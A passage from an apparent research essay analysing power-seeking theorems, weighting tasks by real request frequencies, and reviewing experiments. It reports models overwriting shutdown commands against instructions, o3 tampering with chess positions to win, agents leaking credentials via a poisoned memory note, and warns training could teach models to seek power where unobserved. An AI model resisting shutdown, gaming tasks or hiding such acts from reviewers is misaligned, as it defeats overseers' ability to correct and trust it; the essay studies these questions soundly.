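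Prompted goals are closer to the smooth kind. Someone who asks for the south report will be about equally happy with any world in which it arrives and nothing else goes wrong. Gallow's independence assumption therefore makes his results a poor guide to prompts. Dropping that assumption doesn't restore the general case for power-seeking, because the technology step helps only if the requested result is far enough from the current state of the world. Gallow asked his critics which distribution he should have used instead. One reader thought that every distribution was arbitrary except the one produced by real training.

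### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney keeps the assumption of ignorance about goals but drops the independence assumption. His agent moves through a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes and maximises expected utility. He treats permuted goals as equally likely, and assumes that every region of possible goals has positive probability and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

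Convergence on the more powerful of two options can be *weak* (the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other), *strict* (more likely) or *absolute* (the agent chooses it with probability 1). Each kind must hold under every distribution that meets the assumptions. An option gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries over outcomes available, and "wider" can be defined in several ways.

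| What the more powerful option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other option offers, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Strict |

The second row describes a resource such as money or computing power, provided it improves the agent's chances of achieving whatever goal it has. Every agent that cares about anything will want such a resource, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Gallow objected that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that power is valuable is true by definition and tells us very little. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but the claim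 that agents will take risks for such a resource is a real prediction about their behaviour.

He applies the same idea to survival. A dead agent faces a single lottery that it can no longer influence. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, then it has that option and usually others.

### Why power can't rank every option

These comparisons often fail to apply, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can fill all the gaps. With four outcomes, his proof uses these two options:

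- *Veto*: the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- *Boost*: the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one will choose the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome will choose the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Either pattern can be symmetrical, with every outcome equally likely to be the odd one out. Knowing that permuted goals are equally likely therefore doesn't tell us which option the agent will prefer. (Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can't settle it either, because every member of one orbit favours the veto and every member of another favours the boost.)

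We need to know how demanding the agent's goals are, and we can sometimes tell from the prompt. "Get me the south report" resembles the goal with one good outcome, while "do what you like as long as you don't delete the archive" resembles the goal with one bad outcome. The agent would need a different kind of power for each.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to give better predictions when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It would no longer matter whether the agent would rather have a veto or a boost, because it would have both. Most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to seek it. He thinks convergence may predict little in a world like the present one, where many actors hold power and even the strongest can't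 get everything they want.

An agent can also have his kind of power without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. The danger to people arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### What each result assumes about goals

| | What a goal gives a value to | Which goals are likely |
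|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar | Each state, on every visit | All goals that fit the training, equally |
| Gallow | Each complete history of the world | Each history's value is independent, with the same average |
| Tarsney | Each final outcome | Permuted goals equally, with no region of goals ruled out |

The disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about survival comes mostly from the middle column. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes. In the choices that Gallow considers most realistic, a world includes a record of what Sia did, so the two never lead to the same world and Sia might prefer either. Survival then offers at most a relabelled copy of what death offers, and that guarantees only weak convergence. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, but says that an observer who knows nothing about the agent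 should consider a liking for it equally probable. Developers who train a model to accept shutdown do know something about the agent.

Thorstad takes Gallow's work as support for his view that nobody can predict harmful power-seeking without substantial assumptions about the agent. Krakovna and Kramar's paper also fits that view, since its prediction assumes that the compatible goals are all equally likely. For prompts, the corresponding assumption would be that people are as likely to ask for the north report as for the south one. Tarsney's absolute convergence doesn't need this assumption, because an option that improves the agent's prospects under every goal does so however often people set each one. But he expects real agents to face such options rarely, if ever, because nearly every choice closes off something that another would have left open.

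## What changes when tasks are weighted by how often people set them

The theorems weight every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and the same is true of the tasks people set in prompts.

The *human task distribution* is how often people give an AI system each possible task. Companies that run AI systems can measure it by counting requests, so the likelihood of each goal set by a prompt doesn't have to be guessed. Weighting all tasks equally is a convention, and it can give the opposite answer from weighting them by this distribution.

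### Voting on whole distributions

The 2021 theorems cover uneven distributions, but only by comparing all the versions of a distribution that relabelling can produce, called its orbit. At least as many of these versions favour B as favour A.

Take the office agent again, but suppose that the company has closed its west office. The agent can still deliver the north report before the shutdown at six, and it still has to postpone the shutdown to deliver either of the others. Now suppose that 98 per cent of requests are for the north report and 1 per cent are for each of the other two. The orbit has three members:

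| | North | South | East | Requests for which the agent postpones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual requests | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| North and south swapped | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| North and east swapped | 1% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

Two of the three distributions favour postponing the shutdown, so the theorem holds. But this company's agent shuts down on time for 98 per cent of its requests. The other two rows describe companies whose staff need different things. Thorstad's objection about permuted values, which he made about a single agent, therefore also applies to a population of users.

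The vote is still useful to someone who knows how unevenly requests are spread across tasks but not which tasks are common. An observer who knows that one report accounts for 98 per cent of requests, but not which report, should expect the agent to postpone its shutdown for two thirds of requests, the average of the three rows. After checking the request log, the observer would lower that estimate to 2 per cent.

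Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when the goal is certain, with all the probability on one reward function. In the eight-state world, for example, if the goal is certain to be resting in a particular state on the left, going left is optimal with probability 1, but most permutations of that goal don't require going left. At the other extreme, a distribution that treats every outcome alike is the only member of its orbit, so the theorem's guarantee applies to it directly.

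Turner has explained the result with the game Minesweeper, in which a player loses by clicking on a hidden mine. If, for every square on the board, either that square or its mirror image hides a mine, a player who clicks at random hits a mine at least half the time. For any other way of choosing squares, either that way or its mirror image hits a mine at least half the time. But a player who knows which squares are safe can click only on those, and it doesn't matter that the mirror-image choices would hit mines.

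### Putting frequencies into the count

Leaving implausible tasks out of Θ amounts to giving them a weight of zero and every other task a weight of one. Turner and Tadepalli don't give a version of their result for weights in between. The derivation below is new, but it only adds frequencies to their counting argument.

Let w(t) be the share of all requests that set task t. Prompts are finite pieces of text, so the possible tasks form a countable list and their shares add up to 1. Let W(A) be the total share of tasks that favour A, and W(B) the total share that favour B. Suppose that the agent meets the three conditions for being retargetable from A to B with n permutations, and that for every task t favouring A, each permuted task is at least c times as common as the original:

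w(φᵢ·t) ≥ c × w(t)

The rest takes three steps:

1. Take one task t that favours A. It has n permuted versions, which all favour B, and together they make up at least nc × w(t) of all requests.
2. Do the same for every task that favours A. The permuted versions are all different, so nothing counts twice, and adding them up gives W(B) ≥ nc × W(A).
3. Leave out the tied tasks. The share of the remaining requests that favour B is then at least nc/(1 + nc).

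The table gives this guaranteed share for several values of n and c.

| | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3 | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| n = 9 | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| n = 99 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When c is 1, the permuted tasks are at least as common as the originals, and the guarantee is the same as in the unweighted theorem. If c is 0.01, the permuted tasks may be only a hundredth as common, and for n = 9 the guarantee falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. The guarantee is at least 50 per cent only when c is at least 1/n.

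In the company with three offices, n is 2 and c is 1/98, so the guaranteed share is 2 per cent. The true share is also 2 per cent, because only the south and east reports favour B, and both are permuted versions of the north task.

In general, though, this is only a lower bound. Suppose that people send 100 requests a day for a task that favours A and one request for each of its nine permuted versions. Then 9 of the 109 requests, or 8 per cent, favour B. If people also send 200 requests a day for unrelated tasks that favour B, B's share rises to 209 of 309, or 68 per cent. The guarantee is still 8 per cent, because it doesn't count the unrelated tasks. So a small c doesn't show that power-seeking is rare. Showing that would require counting the tasks that favour B.

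Because c is a minimum, it is 0 if there is even one of the nine permuted versions that people never send, and the guarantee then disappears. The derivation also works if each permutation has its own ratio, in which case the sum of the ratios replaces nc. If people never send one version but send each of the other eight as often as the original, the sum is 8 and the guaranteed share is 89 per cent.

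A large n helps only up to a limit. If one task that favours A accounts for a tenth of all requests, its permuted versions together can't account for more than nine tenths, so nc can't exceed 9, however large n is. Outcomes that nobody asks for, like the many ways of counting sheep in Dreamland, add nothing to the weighted count.

The bound also applies to the share of tasks that favour B, not the share of runs in which the agent postpones its shutdown. An agent that postpones it in 51 per cent of runs on a task counts as favouring B on that task. If 8 per cent of untied tasks favour B, and the agent either postpones or doesn't on every run, the guaranteed share of runs in which it postpones is only a little over 4 per cent.

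### Are power-seeking goals more complicated?

People argued about how to weight goals before there was much data on prompts. A popular candidate was a *simplicity prior*, which makes a goal half as likely for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. In a forum discussion of Turner's results, a reader asked whether the results would "go out the window" under such a prior.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that the theorems aren't about probability distributions and that the conclusion would probably be similar. He argued that every goal that doesn't favour power has N counterparts that do. A counterpart can be specified by taking the program for the original goal and adding a short step that permutes the goal, so each counterpart should be nearly as simple as the original.

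Another reader found a mistake. If the extra step takes k bits, each counterpart is 2^k times less likely than the original. The N counterparts together make up for this only if k is smaller than log₂ N, but specifying which of the N permutations to use already takes about log₂ N bits. Shah agreed, and claimed instead that power-seeking goals would be only a little less probable than the others. The reader replied that the program must also describe the environment so that it can check which permutations work, and that describing even a very simple environment would take far more than 100 bits. Shah then retracted his original claim.

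The weighted bound shows what went wrong. Let m be the number of extra bits needed for everything except choosing among the n permutations. Then c is roughly 2^−(m + log₂ n), and

nc = n × 2^−(m + log₂ n) = 2^−m

The n cancels out, so more permutations don't improve the guarantee. If m is 15, the guaranteed share of power-seeking goals is about 0.003 per cent, and if m is 100 it is less than one in 10³⁰.

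Turner had proved a similar bound using a single permutation. He thought the true share was much higher, since a goal that favours power may have a short program of its own and need not be built by permuting a harmless goal. That is a fair defence, because a weak lower bound is compatible with a high share, but it leaves the reader's question about the actual share unanswered.

Turner replied in the discussion that his central result is about orbits, and that the result for the uniform distribution is a consequence of it. He had also pointed out elsewhere that a simplicity prior has an orbit like any other distribution, and that most of its permuted versions favour seeking power. Both points are true, but neither shows whether the simplicity prior itself favours seeking power, just as the two swapped rows in the office table don't show what the company actually requests.

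He also argued more directly that a preference for simple goals shouldn't change the results much, because a goal that rewards one action at a certain moment takes about as short a program as a goal that rewards a different action. He was discussing goals that value the agent's own actions, for which he had already found no tendency to seek power. His argument applies quite well to prompts. "Get me the north report" and "Get me the south report" are equally long, so a preference for short instructions would make them equally likely. If one is more common, it's because more people need that report, which can't be learned from any measure of simplicity.

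In a separate thread, a critic proposed defining instrumental convergence by weighting each reward function by the probability that we will meet an AI that pursues it. Turner answered that in the worlds they were discussing, which branch evenly like a tree, equal proportions of all possible distributions favour each of any two actions. He thought it was up to the critic to explain in what sense a tendency could exist there. For a deployed agent, the critic's definition seems more useful, because the company releases the agent to one actual population of users and can use its request logs in place of the simplicity prior the critic had in mind.

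### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The data run to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while computer programming had a fairly small share. More than 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work. In a summary of the study, United Nations University puts practical guidance, such as workout plans and tutoring, at around 29 per cent. Seeking information, such as asking what to look for in a health plan, had grown to 24 per cent.

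A year later, people were using Claude in similar ways. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and sorted them by what they produced. The most common results were explanations, at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

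A request for an explanation or a paragraph is finished once the answer arrives. An assistant explaining photosynthesis needs no passwords or money, and it gains nothing by continuing to run afterward. We could permute such a request into one that does need passwords or money, but c would be large only if people sent the permuted version reasonably often. If most requests are for explanations or paragraphs, the weighted count may go heavily against power-seeking.

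Data on agents matter more than data on chat, however, because a chatbot that only writes replies may have no way to postpone a shutdown, and the comparison between A and B makes sense only where the agent could bring about either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, made by agents that customers had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Claude classified 80 per cent of the calls as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73 per cent as having a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent as irreversible.

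In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, half of all turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted. Very few jobs that short would be cut off by a shutdown at six o'clock.

These figures give qualified support to the view that ordinary tasks are modest. The 0.8 per cent is a share of actions, about 8,000 in this sample. A long task contains many actions, so the share of tasks with at least one irreversible step could be much higher. Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions were simulated, and believes that many of the most alarming ones, such as apparent data thefts, were safety tests.

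The frequencies also change over time. In the Economic Index data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Any value of c therefore applies only to a particular period and product. The value could also fall or rise as users adapt. Staff who know that the office agent switches off at six may stop asking it for reports that arrive overnight, or may ask someone to keep it running.

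### One request or one day's work?

How common a task is also depends on what we count. A question about a recipe and an instruction to build a website are each one request, but the website takes much more work. According to Anthropic, work conversations that produce apps typically use more than three times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as the median conversation, while explanations use about a fifth as many as the median. An app therefore typically takes at least roughly 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. If people asked for 15 explanations for every app, explanations would make up most of the requests, but the two tasks would use about the same number of tokens.

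Real usage shows a gap of this kind. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on a study by OpenAI and three universities that compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. At organisations outside OpenAI, about 17 per cent of active users used Codex, but it produced 63 per cent of the output tokens. Its share of tokens was 16.5 per cent among individual customers and 99.8 per cent among OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's public dataset on ChatGPT messages leaves out Codex and business accounts, and the company says the dataset probably under-represents business and technical uses.

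The right count depends on what we want to predict. We should count requests to estimate the chance that the next one will lead an agent to seek power. Hours of work or tokens are a better, though rough, guide to how often agents will be able to delay a shutdown or gain extra access, because a long job offers more such opportunities than a short one. Anyone who cites the share of requests for recipes and workout plans as evidence that power-seeking will be rare is implicitly counting requests.

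### Tasks worth delegating

Weighting tasks by how often people set them can also strengthen the tendency. People rarely ask an agent for something that would happen anyway, or that they could quickly get themselves. In the original example with four offices, the north figures have already arrived, so a manager may just open the file. If people ask for each of the other three reports ten times as often as for the north one, then c is 10, n is 3, and the guaranteed share of requests that favour postponing the shutdown is 30/31, or 97 per cent, compared with 75 per cent under equal weighting.

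This kind of selection should be strongest for work that people hand over completely. In the Economic Index data, the types of output for which users left the most decisions to Claude were also the ones that used the most computing power, with a correlation of 0.68 across types. OpenAI finds that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task at work as outside it. Delegated jobs are also getting longer. The Next Web reports that Codex requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Active users grew fivefold over the same period, so the number of such requests per user nearly doubled. (The figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product.)

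Longer jobs tend to need more access and get less supervision. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12 per cent of the stops were to request missing credentials or access. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. The most autonomous groups of actions included checking the health of computer systems and watching an inbox for urgent messages. Jobs like these require the agent to keep running.

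But an agent can need access without taking it improperly. In the stops that Anthropic counted, the agent asked for the credentials, and a person could say no. These requests may well count towards B if it contains every outcome in which the agent ends up with more access, although most of them are harmless. But if B contains only outcomes in which the agent takes access without permission, a large share of tasks could need access without a large share favouring B. We can't tell from the list of stops how often agents take access this way, since an agent that found its own way around a restriction wouldn't have stopped to ask.

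Whether human tasks demand more than a random goal also depends on the kind of random goal. A goal that assigned its own value to every detail of the world would be extremely demanding. Almost any human request demands far less, because it leaves most of those details unspecified. But human tasks are likely to be harder than the average simple result that an agent could bring about, because some of those results need no effort and people have little reason to delegate them.

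The usage studies don't provide a value for c, because they sort requests by topic or type of output, and a category such as "documents and reports" would contain both the north report and the south report. To estimate c, a researcher could collect real tasks on which an agent accepts being shut down, swap the features that matter, such as the office names, and look up how often people send the swapped versions. For an agent with n = 3, the swapped versions would have to be at least a third as common as the originals to guarantee that at least half of the untied requests favour staying on.

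## Whether power is worth having when the goal changes with each task

If we weight tasks by how often people set them, we get the share of requests that lead an agent to gain power, but we don't learn whether the agent has any use for that power afterwards. Suppose the office agent gets a password on Monday while fetching the south report, and on Tuesday someone asks it for the east report. The password is gone if the agent begins Tuesday without memory or leftover access. If it has kept the password, it begins Tuesday with more power than anyone gave it for that job.

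### Tasks that stand alone

Early language model agents mostly worked on one task at a time. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes systems such as ReAct and AutoGPT, whose behaviour depended only on the current prompt and a limited amount of recent text. They couldn't learn something in one task and use it in another.

If an agent pursues only its current goal, stops when it finishes and carries nothing over to the next task, the theorem is only about the share of tasks in which the agent takes a power-gaining step. Power can't build up across tasks, because every task starts from the same position.

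Short tasks also leave an agent little time to benefit from gaining power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until it has fetched the coffee. This limits a popular argument for expecting self-preservation, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In a later essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but the agent might not have time.

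A simple calculation shows how long a task has to be. Suppose that gaining access to extra computers takes k minutes and then lets the agent work s times as fast. A task of T minutes now takes k + T/s, so the step saves time only if

T > k × s/(s − 1)

If the step takes 30 minutes and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time only on a task that would otherwise take more than an hour. For a ten-minute task, no increase in speed could make up for the half hour. But if the access lasts, and the agent cares about finishing later tasks quickly, the step saves time overall once there are more than six ten-minute tasks to do.

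A single task can also be long enough to make power worth having. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to give an agent a reason to gather power on a large scale, but says that helping a company grow over five years probably requires a longer view.

### Choosing a position before learning the goal

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER by finding the best policy for each reward function and then averaging the resulting values. POWER is therefore the value of a position to someone who will learn the goal only on arrival and will then pursue it as well as possible.

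In the eight-state world with uniform rewards, shutdown, a terminal state the agent can never leave, had a POWER of 1/2. The right-hand doorway, from which the agent can settle in either of two places, had 2/3. An agent that had to pick one of the two places before learning the rewards would average only 1/2. The extra 1/6 comes from learning the goal before choosing.

A prompted agent usually reads its goal before it acts, which can reverse its choice. In the example where the state with more POWER is the best choice only a third of the time, one route leads to a junction with access to three end states, and the other leads more directly to a junction with access to two of them. With uniform rewards, the three-way junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the two-way junction 2/3, so a very patient agent that will learn its goal at the junction should choose the three-way one. An agent that already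 knows its goal needs the three-way junction only if it wants the end state that the other route can't reach.

Human requests aren't uniform either. Suppose each task gives a reward of 1 for one end state and 0 for the others. A share w of tasks reward the terminal state, and the rest reward one of the two lasting options. The terminal state then has a POWER of w, and the position with two options has a POWER of 1 − w. Keeping options open therefore gives more POWER only when w is below one half. If all three end states are equally common goals, w is 1/3, so the position with two options has a POWER of 2/3 and the terminal state has 1/3. If nine tasks in ten reward the terminal state, it has a POWER of 0.9 and the position with two options has 0.1.

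Turner and colleagues write that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution", and that a distribution rewarding only the terminal state gives that state the maximum POWER. Their general result is that, for most permutations of a distribution, the position with more options has at least as much POWER, but the distribution with w at 0.9 is one of the exceptions.

The threshold of one half depends on every task being worth the same. POWER is an average of values, so a few important tasks can outweigh many trivial ones. If a tenth of tasks need the two options and are worth 20 each, and the others are worth 1 each, the two options have a POWER of 2 and the terminal state has a POWER of 0.9.

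It also assumes that an agent which keeps its options open can't shut down later. Often it can, and the user loses only a little from the delay. Let c be the share of a shutdown task's value that is lost if the agent shuts down late. Staying on then has a POWER of (1 − w) + w(1 − c), or 1 − wc, and it beats immediate shutdown when

w < 1/(1 + c)

If a late shutdown is worthless, c is 1 and the threshold is one half, as before. If a late shutdown loses only a tenth of the value, staying on is the better choice until about 91 per cent of tasks reward shutdown. So an agent that doesn't yet know its next task may have good reason to wait even when most tasks reward shutdown.

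### What carries over

An agent has a reason to gain power for later tasks only if it cares how those tasks go and the power lasts until then. If power lasts, an agent that doesn't care about later tasks can still accumulate it. For example, an agent that obtains one password for each of ten jobs and keeps them all will end up with ten passwords without having planned to collect them.

Even an agent that cares about all its tasks may have no reason to resist being shut down between them. If the company restarts the office agent every morning with its files intact, being off overnight doesn't make it any worse at the next day's request. It has a reason to resist only if the shutdown is permanent or a later task needs work done overnight.

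*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to prevent incidental damage, such as an agent breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. The agent gets a bonus for being able to do an unknown second task in the same surroundings, with every possible goal state equally likely. Breaking the vase reduces the bonus because some possible second tasks need a vase. Like POWER, the bonus averages how well the agent could do under many goals from its current state.

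But the bonus also gave the agent a reason to interfere with people. If someone is eating, the food will soon be gone, and the agent won't be able to do any future task that involves it. The agent can protect its bonus by taking the food away. This incentive depends on which future tasks the agent expects, and it would disappear if the person's meal made none of them harder.

The remedy was to compare the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing. If the agent would need n steps to complete a future task and the idle one would need m, the bonus for that task is γ raised to the larger of n and m. The agent therefore earns nothing extra for being able to finish sooner than the idle one. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance, no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing. For the office agent, doing nothing could mean letting the shutdown happen, and the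 bonus would then give it no reason to stay on. The designer still has to choose the baseline, and the paper leaves open how.

An agent can carry knowledge, as well as access, from one task to the next. Turner and colleagues extend POWER to agents that don't know the best policy. In their example, five end states are available, but two are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, the starting position has a POWER of 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can reach three of the end states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five. The starting position is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from what the agent has learned.

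Developers have begun to train language models to prepare for later tasks. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained a small model on sequences of four tasks, rewarding each attempt for success on the current task and the ones after it. In one game, the model had to cross a grid without falling into holes, using four controls whose directions changed with each environment. Between tasks, it could write itself a note. Training raised its success rate on the first task from 18 to 45 per cent, and on the fourth from 28 to 76 per cent. The model mostly carried over information about the controls, which is harmless. But the same kind of training would reward a model for keeping a password if that helped with later tasks.

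Memory can change an agent's behaviour even without any incentive to prepare. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could read a user's files and run commands. Each agent had a note from its earlier work that would lead it to expose login details if followed uncritically. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work to its memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed login details more often as their memory grew.

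These agents leaked credentials rather than trying to gain them, so the experiment isn't evidence of power-seeking, but it does show that two identical requests can be different parameters in the theorem's sense. If someone swaps "north" for "south" in a prompt without holding the agent's memory fixed, the memory may be what changes its choice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends storing as little memory as possible and ensuring that people can review and revoke it. That would make each task more independent of earlier ones, but it would also sacrifice some of the kind of improvement Chen and colleagues were after.

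### Habits without a lasting goal

A model might also learn to gather power as a habit. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training on those tasks could repeatedly reinforce that behavior. The model might then acquire resources even when a task doesn't require them. Turner, posting as turntrout, argues that AI agents have a decent chance of coming to seek power for its own sake in this way.

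The writer gwern replied that this looks like ordinary prudence, since an agent that could face almost any task should keep some savings or buy a little spare computing power, much as people buy insurance. In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, a commenter relayed Turner's answer that such an agent would simply be seeking power, without serving a broader plan. A reader in a separate comment still thought the behaviour was instrumental, but accepted that an agent might seek too much power because seeking it had so often worked.

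A short task that plainly stands alone can help show whether an agent collects extra access out of habit or to prepare for later tasks. An agent that was only planning ahead would have no reason to collect it, but one acting out of habit might do so anyway. If the agent collected extra access under every prompt, the theorem would add nothing, because changing the goal would not change the choice.

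Chen and colleagues analyse how such a habit could form, using a model with two situations and two actions. Each action is right in one of the situations, and the learner receives only a weak signal of which situation it is in. If the situations are equally common in training, it learns to rely on the signal. If one is more common, it also acquires a bias towards that situation's action, and the bias applies in both situations. When the learner's response to the signal was limited, training in which one situation came up at least 70 per cent of the time made the learner strongly favour the same action in both.

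To apply this to power, let one action be gathering access early and the other be starting work without it. Let ρ be the share of training tasks that need the access. Suppose that lacking it when it is needed costs g, and gathering it needlessly costs h. Extending the calculation to unequal costs, training at first pushes the learner towards gathering access in every task if

ρg > (1 − ρ)h

If failing for lack of access is as bad as gathering it needlessly, this happens when more than half of the training tasks need access. If failing is nine times as bad, more than a tenth is enough. The training tasks may differ a good deal from what users ask for, so a model trained mainly on long jobs that need credentials could pick up a habit that few of its users' requests would justify. The effect is probably weaker in a language model than in this small example, because a request for a recipe is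 easy to tell apart from a request to repair a server.

Training can also discourage the habit. If reviewers penalise needless access heavily enough to make h nine times g, the initial push favours gathering access only when more than 90 per cent of training tasks need it. But the penalty applies only to what reviewers notice. Ngo and colleagues warn that because gaining power often produces results that people reward, negative feedback could teach a model to gain it discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. If reviewers catch one needless acquisition in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large to have the same average effect. A model that can tell which acquisitions reviewers will catch can avoid the penalty by giving up only those.

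## How language models behave when the goal in the prompt is varied

Training could teach a model to gather access it doesn't need, or not to, and we can't calculate which a particular model has learned. Experiments can help us find out, but only if they vary the goal.

### What a good test would look like

In the most useful experiment, researchers would give an agent the same files, permissions and shutdown time in every run and change only the task, using several hundred tasks drawn from a log of real requests. They would run each task many times and count the runs in which the agent took a power-gaining step nobody had requested, such as postponing its shutdown or giving itself extra access.

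This would give them two figures. The first is the share of runs that include such a step, with each task weighted by how often people set it. The second is the share of tasks on which the agent takes the step in more than half of its runs, which is the figure the theorem is about.

The experiment would also need many runs. If the step happens in one run in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

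No published study seems to have sampled its goals from real usage. Researchers have written the goals themselves and have often built the scenario to provoke the behaviour they were looking for.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves of a language model agent navigating a grid to a goal with the best possible moves. The agent's performance held up when the task was changed without becoming easier or harder, and when the agent had more than one goal. This shows retargetability, but the grid gave the agent no way to gain power, so the experiment did not test whether it would seek power.

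### Asking a model what it would do

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the InstrumentalEval benchmark to track one model's behaviour during its training. The benchmark, published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people.

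The prompts give the model quite different goals. In one, it organises a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. In another, it supports an education programme, and in a third it manages three people on a five-day project and must report a delay to a boss who cares only about results. But the obstacle and the temptation change along with the goal, so we can't tell which of the three affects the answer. Some prompts also come close to asking for the behaviour. The conference prompt, for example, tells the model to include any steps that people may not immediately notice. The scenarios are also hypothetical, so the model only describes what it would do.

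Alparslan and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave the same 76 prompts to 16 of these copies. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

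| Stage of training | Answers that counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and three started. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of such answers fell from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end. So reinforcement learning didn't steadily make these models more likely to talk about instrumental goals, although a simple reading of instrumental convergence might suggest it would. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. The ρ from the earlier calculation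 about habits was probably close to zero here, because hardly any training problems needed extra access.

These numbers are uncertain, though. With only 76 prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 to 36 per cent for the first stage and from 5 to 20 per cent for the last. Alparslan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the answers, and they describe its average agreement of 69 per cent with GPT-4o as moderate, but this figure may overstate how far Gemini supports GPT-4o's scores. The two judges agreed on 75.0 per cent of answers at the first stage and 88.2 per cent at the last, exactly the shares that GPT-4o had cleared. The average gap between their scores also equalled GPT-4o's average score. Both matches would occur if Gemini had scored nearly everything at zero, so the rise and fall seems to depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone.

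Alparslan and colleagues also labelled each prompt by whether its tone was harmful, whether its goal served a social good and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together, these labels explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores at a given stage. They are the study's closest measure of whether the content of the goal matters, and the effect looks small.

### Shutdown, chess and blackmail

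Other tests keep the goal simple and add an obstacle. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which models were asked to shut themselves down partway through a series of mathematics problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. This is close to the office agent's problem with the south report, because a model that shuts down leaves its problems unfinished. In the matching case, like the north report, the model would be able to finish the problems before shutting down. If models interfered with the shutdown just as often then, the unfinished goal would not be the reason.

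In another experiment, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. Both models had the same goal, so a goal alone is a poor predictor of what a model will do to achieve it.

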